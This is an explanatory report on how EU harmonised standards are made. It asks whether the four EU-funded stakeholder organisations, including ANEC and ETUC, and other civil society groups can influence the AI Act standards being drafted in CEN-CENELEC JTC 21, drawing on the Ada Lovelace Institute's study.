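# ANEC, ECOS and EU-funded civil society participation as a model for AI standards

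## How EU standards gain legal force and who is funded to represent the public

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), Christine Galvagna asked whether civil society groups could bring expertise in fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, to the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act. EU law already offers four organisations funding to take part in writing European standards: ANEC represents consumers, ECOS environmental interests, ETUC workers and SBS small firms.

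A standard is a technical document, such as a test method or a set of design rules, that companies can choose whether to follow. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the main EU law on standards, allows three private organisations to adopt European standards. CEN covers most industries, CENELEC covers electrical engineering and ETSI covers telecommunications. At the end of 2025, CEN and CENELEC had 22,809 European standards by their own count, and about half (11,432) were identical to international standards.

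### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

For many products, from boats to explosives, the EU legislates under the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers set general goals in the law, called "essential requirements", and leave the technical detail to standards. The EU adopted this approach because its legislative process was too slow to write technical specifications for industry. The approach depends on lawmakers keeping the political choices. Under a recital of the EU's 2012 Regulation, essential requirements should be precise enough that standards organisations do not misinterpret them. Commission guidance from 2015, which Galvagna cites, treats the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as a choice for the European Parliament.

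The EU's law on recreational boats fits that description. It sets maximum noise levels in decibels, leaving a standards committee to work out only matters such as how to measure the noise. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems, such as some used in education or biometric identification, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. If a face recognition system wrongly matches one person in a thousand, whether that is good enough depends on who those people are and what happens to them next, and no measurement can settle that. Galvagna argues that the decision falls to the committee that writes the standard or, if there is no standard, to the company that sells the system. Galvagna was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the Act adopted in 2024 kept the phrase.

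This contrast may be slightly overstated. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna that industry representatives also interpret vague essential requirements in other product areas, usually in line with what companies already do. The AI Act differs because more of it is vague, and because its vague terms concern rights, which have no agreed unit of measurement like the decibel.

Before requesting a standard, the Commission must consult the European standards organisations and the funded stakeholder organisations. It then sends the request to one or more of the three standards organisations, stating what the standard must contain and when it is due. The recipient has a month to accept or refuse. A European standard that is produced in response to such a request and supports EU product legislation is called a "harmonised standard".

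A working group of experts under a technical committee drafts the standard. The group's convenor judges when the participants have reached consensus, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. The draft can then go to the Enquiry, a public comment period in which the national standards bodies collect comments from their own countries. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies take a formal vote. After publication, each national body must adopt the standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, according to SBS's *How are standards drafted*.

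After a successful vote, the Commission and the standards organisation assess whether the document meets the original request. The Commission relies on "HAS consultants" (short for harmonised standards), private contractors who comment on drafts and later advise on whether to accept the result. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls for these consultants typically ask for a master's degree or experience in the relevant industry, not knowledge of human rights law. If the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. The Regulation allows a member state or the European Parliament, but not the four funded organisations, to lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission may refuse, restrict or withdraw the reference.

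Citation creates the presumption of conformity. When a national market surveillance authority, the office that polices products, examines a product built to the cited standard, it must start by assuming that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption does not protect a company completely. A company may also use its own technical solution, but it must then show that the solution is adequate, which is a strong reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary on paper. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act also lets the Commission write substitutes, called common specifications.

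In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard a dispute over crushed rock sold to an Irish building firm. It held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote the standard and compliance is voluntary. The Court can therefore interpret such standards.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), was about who may read such a standard. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toys, and it had refused. As Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*, the Court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure and overturned a 2021 ruling in the Commission's favour. CEN and CENELEC maintain that harmonised standards are still copyrighted, and sales of standards pay for part of their work. The Commission has since proposed free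 public repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to them. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna that access to finished standards does not change how standards on fundamental rights are drafted, which is still behind closed doors and by people with a very limited range of expertise.

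### Who holds the votes

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, and under the principle of national delegation, everyone else is supposed to take part at the European level through them. A trade union or company that wants a say joins its national body's "mirror committee", which forms the country's position, and delegates present that position there. In a joint committee such as JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up to write the AI Act's standards, each country sends one common delegation.

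In theory, the delegates represent a consensus of all the interested parties in their home countries, according to *Annex III organizations* by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards. People inside the process told Galvagna that in practice most of the experts in working groups are employees of large companies. One of them, David Filip, who takes part in JTC 21's work, pointed out that few other organisations can pay full-time staff to write standards. There is no headcount to support the claim, since Galvagna interviewed only a small number of people and the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public. But it agrees with older research on standards bodies that Galvagna cites, and the explanation is convincing because a standard takes years to write and somebody has to pay for the meetings.

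The vote on an ordinary European standard has two tests, which the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) set out separately for each organisation:

| | Share of votes cast | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | at least 55% in favour | countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | simple majority | at least 71% of weighted votes, using a fixed weight for each country |

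Abstentions don't count towards either test. If thirty members of CEN voted, at least seventeen would have to vote yes, and the countries voting yes would also need at least 65% of the thirty countries' combined population. Countries that together have more than 35% of that population can therefore defeat a draft, however many smaller countries support it. A consumer group or union without a vote has to persuade delegations country by country, and the large countries matter most.

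Under the 2022 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, the Commission may now request standards only from an organisation in which national standards bodies alone decide whether to accept the request, which new projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. A "national standards body" is legally one that an EU member state has notified to the Commission. This excludes some members of CEN and CENELEC, such as those from Britain and Turkey, and the companies that are members of ETSI.

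To implement the amendment, CEN and CENELEC count votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for only the "Blue-type" members. If the two counts give different results, the matter goes back for discussion, and under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* the Blue-type members make the final decision.

The amendment did not give civil society a vote. If anything, it made one harder to obtain, because the word "exclusively" is now in the law. CEN and CENELEC cannot give ANEC or ETUC a vote on adopting an AI Act standard unless the EU changes the Regulation.

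### Article 5, Annex III and the grants

By the end of the 2000s, EU institutions had concluded that national delegation did not work as described, which strengthened the case for a separate European voice for consumers or workers. According to KAN, the Commission noted in 2009 that the representation of important groups in society was weak or fragmented in many member states. In an October 2010 resolution, the European Parliament called civil society's representation in national bodies "weak" relative to industry's. It also recognised a need for financial and political support at the European level, both of which the 2012 Regulation provided.

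Article 5 requires the European standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social interests, in particular through EU-funded organisations. The duty covers proposals for new work, technical discussion, comments on drafts and the revision of existing standards. It does not give these groups a right to decide, and it largely leaves the standards organisations to settle how the funded organisations take part. In practice, the funded organisations send observers to technical committees and experts to working groups. They can also submit formal Opinions and appeal decisions, but they cannot vote.

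Annex III of the Regulation (unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses) describes four kinds of organisation that can receive funding, representing small and medium-sized enterprises, consumers, environmental interests and social interests. Each must be non-governmental and non-profit, and its statutory aims must include representing its group in European standardisation. Each also needs a mandate from national non-profit organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. The annex refers to "a European organisation" in each category, and the Commission funds only one in each.

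One argument for such a high threshold is that an organisation with mandates from 18 countries has a better claim to speak for Europe's consumers than one that appoints itself. But specialist groups, including those that know most about digital rights, rarely have national counterparts in 18 countries that could mandate them. None of the civil society organisations at Galvagna's workshop met the condition. The Commission may adapt the criteria on non-profit status and representativeness, but Article 20 bars it from adding or abolishing a category, so a funded place for fundamental rights would need new legislation. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the whole Regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), but the 2012 text is still in force.

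Eligible organisations apply for funding after a call for proposals, and the Commission may award a grant for a particular project or an operating grant towards running costs. The money can pay for staff and technical work, legal and scientific studies, training experts, and informing members about standards. A framework partnership agreement sets the general conditions, and each organisation reports every year on its membership and activities. The Regulation does not guarantee a sum, so the Commission decides the amounts and, where necessary, the maximum share of costs it will cover. It cannot automatically cut an operating grant on renewal.

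When the EU pays the standards organisations to develop a standard that the Commission has requested, payment depends on meeting the deadline and on appropriate representation of the four groups. In principle, this gives CEN and CENELEC a financial reason to include the organisations representing those groups.

### The four organisations

ANEC (*Association Normalisation Européenne pour les Consommateurs*), founded in 1995, represents consumers and specialises in standards. It sends people to European committees and supplies research and ready-made positions to national consumer groups that want to take part in standards work in their own countries but cannot afford to prepare these materials themselves.

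ECOS, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, dates from 2001 and does the same job for environmental organisations. The Commission and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) jointly provide part of its funding, according to *Four reasons why societal stakeholders and SMEs make EU standards stronger*, a leaflet ECOS produced for all four organisations.

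The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), founded in 1973, is much older. It represents Europe's national trade unions generally, and standards are a small part of its work. National unions can comment on documents through its standardisation committee and AI taskforce without sitting in the European meetings.

Small Business Standards (SBS) followed in 2013, after the Regulation created a category for it. It pays for small-business experts to join drafting groups and says it represents 22 million firms. These are the firms it speaks for, not its members, since its mandate comes from business associations.

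"Civil society" is an imprecise label for the four organisations because SBS represents small firms. Annex III requires the consumer, environmental and social organisations to be independent of industry and commercial interests, but necessarily omits this condition for the organisation representing small firms. In December 2026, SBS issued its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, both business associations. Small firms have a real grievance about standards that large competitors write to suit themselves. But if a committee were considering a costly test for bias in hiring software, SBS's position might be closer to that of the large companies than to ETUC's.

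## What the four organisations can do and what they have achieved

ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS can join any technical committee or working group in CEN and CENELEC without applying. Their best chance of changing a standard is in a working group, where they have the same rights as an engineer from a manufacturer. They also observe the general sessions of the technical boards, which oversee the committees.

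### Joining, commenting and objecting

The latest counts of the bodies open to each organisation come from CEN's report to the Commission for 2025 and from CENELEC (2025), which covers 2024.

| | CEN bodies, 2025 | CENELEC bodies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOS | 236 | 94 |
| ANEC | 215 | 73 |
| SBS | 212 | 28 |
| ETUC | 58 | not listed |

Adding the two columns would count some bodies twice, because both include the committees that CEN and CENELEC run jointly. The figures also measure access, and an organisation with access may not attend. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who works on standards for ETUC, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that following a single standard takes two to ten hours a month. CEN lists ANEC in 117 working groups. If each were writing only one standard, ANEC would need 234 to 1,170 hours a month to follow them all, or roughly one and a half to seven people working full time.

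The organisations therefore have to choose which standards to work on. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to run its standards work and between 14 and 17 active experts, according to slides it presented to CEN and CENELEC committee officers in January 2026. It takes on a project only if the standard directly affects workers and ETUC has both a suitable expert and the money for several years of work. It also has to choose early, because working groups disregard people who arrive only for the important later stages, according to Saint-Aubin. Other civil society representatives told the Institute that they had to attend nearly every meeting to stay credible.

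The four organisations can argue their case in the working group and send written comments on a draft at the Enquiry and again at the formal vote. ANEC's *List of comments 2024* has 153 entries on child safety alone. Committees can reject comments, so this number is a measure of effort rather than results.

An Opinion is a favourable or unfavourable verdict on the whole draft. The boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed in November 2016 to introduce Opinions, and ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have been able to use them since January 2017. SBS got the same right on 2 September 2024. SBS still discusses the follow-up to Opinions in a separate group for small firms, while the other three share a group for societal interests.

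CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* allows an organisation to submit an Opinion during the Enquiry and during the formal vote. National bodies can read the Opinion while the ballot is open, and it appears again beside the result. After the Enquiry, the committee considers it together with the comments and decides what to do about it. After the formal vote, the committee should consider the Opinion, especially an unfavourable one, at the first opportunity, usually its next meeting. The organisation then hears what the committee decided.

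An unfavourable Opinion cannot stop a standard because it has no effect on the vote count. An organisation that wants different wording must also submit a comment. The formal vote has usually closed by the committee's next meeting, so an objection that failed to persuade the voters will mostly matter for a later revision.

CEN received 57 Opinions in 2025, of which 38 were favourable, 15 were unfavourable and 4 were abstentions. CENELEC received 37 in 2024, 11 of them unfavourable. Most Opinions support the draft. In 2023, for example, ANEC submitted a favourable Opinion on a standard for carry cots that it had helped to write, and every vote cast was in favour. ANEC also used the Opinion to ask the working group to split the standard in two, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the adoption of a new CEN standard*. Opinions can therefore be useful as public notes about what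 should come next. ETUC, however, told the committee officers that the right to submit Opinions was "nice to have" but had "limited teeth", and that it hardly uses it.

The last resort is an appeal. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Institute that ANEC makes fewer appeals than it would like because they take so much work.

### What changed in the standards

ANEC's best-documented success concerns household appliances. According to *ANEC and the revision of the EN 60335 standards*, by ANEC's director-general, Stephen Russell, the European safety standards for products such as ovens, toasters and vacuum cleaners generally did not cover unsupervised use by children and infirm people. In 2003 ANEC surveyed parents in five countries. Two thirds of those with children aged 4 to 13 said their children used at least one appliance, and 35% of parents had not supervised the first use of a vacuum cleaner.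 A legal study in 2004 found a gap between the standards and the EU law they supported, and in 2006 the Commission asked CENELEC to review the standards.

ANEC then took part in the CENELEC working group on vulnerable users and brought in blind experts. The revisions, adopted between 2008 and 2011, introduced a child-sized probe for testing holes and gaps. They also required switches that users could feel, hear or see working, moved safety information to the front of the instructions in larger print, and lowered surface temperature limits. ANEC estimates that the changes make more than 500 million appliances sold each year safer and more accessible.

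ANEC got less than it wanted on temperature, however. Giovannini told the Institute about an international committee that set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances. ANEC had gathered evidence from scientific experts in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but the industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believes they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. Russell counts lower temperatures among the European gains but lists a further reduction as still to be achieved. The two accounts are compatible if ANEC won a partial reduction in Europe and lost the argument for a safer limit internationally, though the order of events is unclear.

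ANEC's *Success stories* describes many more cases, including one about personal music players. Some could reach 120 decibels, and the standards set no limit. ANEC started a campaign in 2007, the Commission requested new standards, and since 2012 the default limit has been 85 decibels. Users can raise it to 100 but then get a warning after every 20 hours of listening. ANEC says its campaign encouraged the Commission to act. But an EU scientific committee had also warned that up to 10 million people risked permanent hearing loss, and that warning might have been enough by itself.

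The safety standards for window blinds are stronger evidence of ANEC's influence. Blind cords can strangle small children. ANEC raised the problem with the Commission in 2010, the Commission set out safety requirements in 2011, and new standards followed in 2014. ANEC says its representatives were the only child safety experts who worked on the standards.

With the appliances, the music players and the blinds, ANEC first went to the Commission, which then asked the standards organisations to deal with the problem. Those requests probably mattered more than any right ANEC had inside the committee. A working group with a written request to protect unsupervised children can't easily reply that such children are outside its scope. Without such a request, ANEC tends to achieve less. For example, it got reflectors into a 2023 standard for pushchairs used for jogging or skating, but it is still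 asking for them on ordinary pushchairs.

The Commission can also step in after a standard has been drafted. Giovannini helped write a European standard for lifts that covered the colour contrast of the buttons. Most of the drafters represented five dominant lift manufacturers, and they chose a contrast too low for people with impaired sight. The Commission declined to cite the standard in the Official Journal because it did not meet the accessibility requirements, so the manufacturers got no presumption of conformity from it. ANEC had lost the argument in the working group, and the refusal did not by itself produce a better standard.

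ECOS's clearest cases concern refrigerants. Propane does little harm to the climate but is flammable, so safety standards limit how much of it (the "charge") a refrigerator or heat pump may contain. The old limits were so tight that they kept propane out of many products and favoured gases with a much stronger warming effect. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the global counterpart of CENELEC, raised the limit for commercial refrigeration. The proposal failed in April and passed only after a recount, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Flammable refrigerants*. In *Warming the market up for natural refrigerants*, ECOS claims only to have followed the process as closely as it could.

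The IEC made a similar change for air conditioners and heat pumps in April 2022, after more than six years of revision, according to IIR's *Adoption of long-awaited standard for flammable refrigerants*. ECOS acknowledges that no civil society organisation took part in developing this standard. It sent national standards bodies a position paper, ECOS (2022), explaining how the old limits obstructed the use of propane, and asked them to vote yes. They approved the standard, but ECOS used none of its special rights to influence the vote, since anyone can write to a national standards body. Europe was then slow to adopt both changes, and ECOS complained of "unnecessary administrative delays".

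In *International standardisation that works for the environment* (2021), ECOS also claims a key role in ending the default use of chemical flame retardants in screens. It worked in an alliance with environmental and health groups and research institutes, so its own contribution is hard to isolate.

There is much less evidence of what ETUC and SBS have achieved. ETUC lists hairdressers' gloves, emergency stop devices and face masks among the standards it has supported, but does not say what it changed in them. In an example Saint-Aubin gave the Institute, ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and its suggestions appeared in only one footnote. Evidence that SBS changed a standard is even harder to find. SBS (2024) credits the Regulation with making the system significantly more inclusive, but says that small firms' interests are often still underrepresented. These statements about representation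 do not identify any result that SBS achieved.

In Giovannini's most striking example, six years of ANEC contributions changed a single line. This may not be as bad as it sounds. Six years is also the average time from the Commission's request for a harmonised standard to its citation, so ANEC may just have stayed for the whole process. David Filip, the JTC 21 participant, told the Institute that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three of their lines in a finished standard, because the editing is so intensive. A single line can also matter more than twenty pages of definitions if, for example, it sets a temperature limit.

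Filip's point is fair for individual experts, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about industry as a whole. If twenty company employees each get two lines into a standard and broadly agree with one another, industry has forty lines and ANEC has one. A company may also have no need to change a draft because it already describes what the company does.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Nearly all these accounts come from the organisations themselves, which depend on grants and so have a reason to publish successes. They also have a reason to stress their difficulties when asked about barriers to participation.

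The most important outside assessment is the European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). The Commission found the Regulation "moderately effective" in increasing participation by small firms and civil society, but said that their real impact "is often considered limited", partly because they lack money, capacity and skills. The evaluation drew on a study by outside consultants and on workshops and other contacts with stakeholders, including academic experts, so it is broader than any one organisation's account. Still, "considered limited" is a report of people's opinions. According to ANEC (2025), the full evaluation adds that the four organisations do not always feel that taking part leads to results. The Commission also has an interest in the findings, because it funds the four organisations.

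To learn more, a researcher would need the successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change, which committees generally keep confidential. Even the Commission lacks some committee records. According to the European Ombudsman, when someone asked the Commission for the minutes of a JTC 21 working group and the affiliations of the committee's experts, it replied in August 2025 that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents on affiliations.

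The papers would solve only part of the problem, because nobody can know what appliance standard CENELEC would have written without ANEC. A manufacturer might have proposed the child-sized probe anyway. Some influence also goes unrecorded, such as when a working group drops a weak proposal because everyone knows that the ETUC expert will object. Since the organisations pick committees where they expect to be useful, their results there are a poor guide to what they would achieve elsewhere.

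One practical check would be to find standards that received an unfavourable Opinion at the Enquiry but a favourable one at the formal vote, and compare the two texts. This would miss anything the working group settled before the Enquiry, but it would link a recorded objection to a particular change.

### Votes, money and national members

Giovannini finds it even harder to influence a vote on a standard than to influence its content. ETUC told the committee officers that working through the national bodies would take 34 experts, one for each country in CEN and CENELEC, and that it does not have them.

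National consumer groups and unions could in principle do this work in their national standards bodies. But Giovannini says the consumer voice in those bodies is "frequently absent and disregarded". Some of ANEC's national counterparts missed meetings and lost their good standing under the rules, and the national body ignored their contributions. Those that attend usually face many more company representatives, who can outvote them. Saint-Aubin says most trade unionists are already overbooked.

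In 57% of national standards bodies, representatives of small firms and societal interests have permanent places in governing or advisory structures, while 27% have no such measures, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). ECOS prepared it with CEN, CENELEC, ETSI, the other three organisations and several more partners. However, a seat on an advisory board is not the same as a seat on the mirror committee, which decides how the country votes.

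Money is the other constraint. A company that pays an engineer to write standards can expect to earn something back by selling products that comply, but a union or consumer group can't. ANEC says its EU funding was about €400,000 lower in real terms in 2025 than in 2007, although its work had expanded. It has raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017 but sees no alternative to EU financing. ANEC depends on the Commission for both its budget and the requests that preceded its largest successes. It still criticises Commission policy in public, but it would struggle to replace the money if its grant were cut.

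### When the drafting happens outside Europe

The rights described above apply in CEN and CENELEC, but many European standards begin elsewhere. In June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its global counterpart, and 74.4% of CENELEC's came from the IEC. About 40% of the roughly 3,400 standards that support EU laws are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications, according to the ECOS report.

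The four organisations have no automatic right to join ISO or IEC committees. Each must apply for "liaison" status one committee at a time, and the committee's national members vote on the application. Committees have rejected requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. They have no deadline for deciding, so an organisation can miss an important round of comments while it waits. A liaison organisation can comment on drafts but has no vote and no right to submit an Opinion.

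When a European committee follows the international work, the four organisations can still take part through that committee, but often only after the international experts have reached a consensus. If the European and international procedures run in parallel, ANEC can comment during the European Enquiry but cannot defend its comments at the ISO or IEC meeting that decides on them. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard directly, which leaves even less room for changes.

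The EU's duty to include these groups still applies when the Commission has requested the standard, wherever the experts draft it. That duty is hard to enforce because CEN and CENELEC cooperate with ISO and the IEC under private agreements that the Regulation does not govern. In a 2022 legal opinion for ECOS, the academics Mariolina Eliantonio and Annalisa Volpato found that neither the Regulation nor the Commission's contractual relationship with the standards organisations sets conditions for moving the drafting to the international level. Europe can write its own standard if an international one does not fit EU law, but somebody must first notice the problem and persuade the national bodies that a separate text is worthwhile.

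ANEC says it lacks the resources to engage systematically in ISO and the IEC. Its remaining demands on household appliances, which include cooler surfaces and a smaller test finger for very young children, are now largely a matter for an IEC committee. ANEC takes part there through another organisation, Consumers International.

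## What the report found about AI standards and how participation has developed since

When Galvagna began her interviews in spring 2022, JTC 21 was less than a year old and the Commission had not yet formally asked it for any standards, so the committee was still working out what its job would be.

### A small study of a new committee

Galvagna compared the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with the EU's general rules on standards, and interviewed seven people. Professor James Davenport of the University of Bath, Ansgar Koene of the consultancy EY and Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly represented the British standards body in JTC 21. David Filip worked for Huawei in Ireland. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC spoke for consumers, and Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress spoke for workers.

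On 9 June 2022 she also held an online workshop for civil society groups with no experience of European standards. Twenty-five people attended and fewer than half answered the polls, so each poll result is based on at most twelve answers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute discloses that Galvagna found most interviewees through web searches, LinkedIn and referrals, and that most of the other experts she identified declined to talk. She also belonged to ETUC's AI taskforce, and her student-led non-profit had applied unsuccessfully to join European standards work in 2021.

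The seven interviews can show how a problem arises, but they are too few to establish how many members of JTC 21 hold a view. They are most persuasive where people with different interests agree. For example, Koene, Filip and Saint-Aubin work for a consultancy, a technology company and a trade union confederation, and all three said that standards experts try not to make decisions that belong to lawmakers. Galvagna's legal argument is based on the text of the Act and does not depend on the interviews.

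### Why the hard choices fall to AI companies

The argument starts with the wording of the 2021 proposal. A provider (a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) had to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remained was "acceptable", which meant that somebody had to decide which risks were acceptable.

JTC 21's experts did not think they should be the ones to weigh one right against another, which courts and legislatures normally do. Koene said that the working groups "dance around" such questions because members feel they "do not have the right" to answer them. Filip gave the example of a dangerous workplace, where a technical committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how far an employer may intrude on workers' privacy to prevent an injury.

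The experts therefore planned to write standards about procedure and documentation. These standards specify which steps a provider should take and what it should record, so that public authorities can check the system against limits the authorities have set. But Galvagna found no sign that anyone would set those limits. The Commission had published no plans to do so, and the international standards then in progress did not address the political questions either. A provider could follow every step and still have to decide alone how much risk to people's rights was acceptable.

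Davenport illustrated this with software that shortlists job applicants. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the employer wants a shortlist of ten. The list needs five women if it should have equal numbers of men and women, but three if it should reflect the applicants. Davenport pointed out that no UK or EU law specifies which rule to use, yet the program has to produce a list. A standard could require the developer to measure the result and record the reasons for it, but the developer would still choose the rule.

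Procedure and interpretation are harder to separate than the experts suggested. Giovannini noted that even a standard on record-keeping can affect someone's right to an effective remedy. If the standard lets an employer keep too few records of how the software ranked applicants, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove discrimination. A committee that refuses to discuss rights will therefore still make some decisions that affect them, probably without realizing it.

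JTC 21's drafts since then mostly fit Galvagna's prediction. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft on risk management offers methods for judging whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. The draft on bias covers bias that the provider or the organisation using the system did not intend, in line with their own specifications and "within the framework of the AI Act". In Davenport's example, that seems to let whoever writes the specification choose between three women and five, unless the final text is stricter.

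The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it would use a checklist when deciding whether to approve standards. Under the checklist, a standard should not interpret legal requirements, but should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet both criteria for boat noise, where the law sets the limit, but it is difficult to see how it could for an "acceptable" risk to privacy.

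### What the experts wanted from civil society

Most of the technologists Galvagna interviewed welcomed civil society for the perspectives it brought, not for legal advice. Koene chaired a group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. Participants without computing backgrounds gave that group the idea for annexes on cultural differences and on how legal systems treat bias. Social scientists led the work of identifying affected people beyond the groups the law specifically protects. Filip said Saint-Aubin had steered an ISO group towards decent work when its other members were thinking mainly about industry and innovation.

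Leon Smith wanted expertise relevant to the standard's subject. For a banking standard, he would welcome an expert on homelessness, but not necessarily one on voting rights. Davenport thought that having civil society groups interpret the Act's vague terms would not help, because those terms had no workable definition.

This weakens the case for protecting fundamental rights by adding civil society seats. More civil society experts could improve the procedures, for example by making companies test their systems on people they would otherwise overlook. But the experts could not tell a company what result was acceptable, because the committee does not want to decide that. In one chapter, Galvagna calls civil society participation the most promising way to fill the gap in the Act, but in her summary she says it is unlikely to supply the political and legal guidance that providers need, and her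 interviews support the summary.

### The cost of taking part

A group without Annex III funding can apply to CEN and CENELEC for liaison status, which also carries no vote, if it has member organisations in at least four CEN and CENELEC countries. Fewer than a quarter of the groups polled at the workshop, at most two, qualified. The interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, ForHumanity, which specialises in independent audits of AI.

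Time was the barrier the groups mentioned most. Work on one standard takes two to ten hours a month for two to five years, or 48 to 600 hours in total. Filip and Saint-Aubin expected AI standards to take closer to five years. Most of the groups polled were sure they could not spare the time, and none was sure it could.

Following the whole committee is much harder. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed 22 documents in progress in JTC 21's working groups that December. At Saint-Aubin's rate, following them all would take 44 to 220 hours a month, and the upper figure exceeds a full-time job. Following only the nine documents most directly tied to the AI Act would take 18 to 90 hours. Some weeks are also busier than these averages suggest. In March 2026, the experts on quality management planned to spend five days in London going through comments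 on a single draft.

The EU grants have to cover all of the four organisations' work on standards, including AI. The Commission puts the average annual grant at €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. One full-time AI expert would be a modest expense for SBS but a large one for ETUC, which must also monitor standards on gloves and emergency stop devices.

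### Who has joined since 2022

The Commission formally requested the AI standards in May 2023. In its earlier draft request, it had already told CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and gather expertise in fundamental rights. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the adopted Act. CEN and CENELEC must now report every six months on their efforts to help small firms and societal groups participate effectively, but this requirement does not reserve any seats for them.

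JTC 21 had started on the problem before either request. In January 2023, two months before Galvagna's report came out, it set up a Task Group Inclusiveness on the initiative of ETUC and SBS. An ETUC representative chairs the group, and someone from ANEC has since become co-chair. It meets monthly, with a few industry representatives and Commission officials taking part. The group's best-known product is the newsletter quoted above, for which ETUC provides the secretariat. The newsletter had around 500 subscribers by early 2026 and lists the drafts open for comment, which is useful when the drafts themselves are confidential.

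All four Annex III organisations follow the AI work, but to different degrees. SBS has the most influential position because it convenes the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the convenor judges whether there is consensus. ANEC has experts in every working group. It also set up a task force on AI and consumers, with nine experts from eight countries, that first met in April 2025. ETUC takes part in the technical discussions of several working groups.

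ECOS participates much less. The Commission says ECOS seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions, and ETUC did not list it among the groups at JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025. JTC 21 does have work relevant to ECOS, as it is writing guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI.

The arrival of rights specialists matters more for Galvagna's question. The Commission names three as active participants: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, the European network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen. 5Rights, Equinet and ForHumanity were represented, and people from SaferAI, a non-profit focused on AI risks, came as part of their national delegations.

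In 2022 the interviewees could name only one such group, so this is progress. It also shows that a determined specialist can join JTC 21 without being one of the four funded organisations. But only a handful of groups have done so, and most of those at Galvagna's workshop could not have spared the time. Equinet, as a network of public bodies, is also not a typical campaign group.

### What has happened to the drafts

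By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal. ETUC's two newsletters list the stage each of the nine main documents had reached.

| Subject | Latest stage, December 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | failed its Enquiry vote |
| Risk management | with the Commission for review before the Enquiry |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | with the Commission for review before the Enquiry |
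| Accuracy and robustness | about to go to the Commission |
| Bias | in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Datasets | in drafting, due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| System logging (led by ISO and the IEC) | in its Enquiry until 10 February |
| Cybersecurity | in redrafting after the Commission's comments |
| Conformity assessment | draft due in December 2025 |

The quality management standard, the first to reach the Enquiry, attracted 1,288 comments and won too few votes, both by number of countries and by population. Commission officials blamed the delays in JTC 21 largely on a shortage of technical expertise, not on the number of interests represented. At the Copenhagen meeting they pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The pressure has eased a little since then. An amendment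 to the AI Act postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Working faster puts small organisations at a disadvantage. JTC 21's new calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments, and a union with one AI expert will find these harder to meet than a company with five. To finish the risk management standard sooner, the working group also set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up again in 2026.

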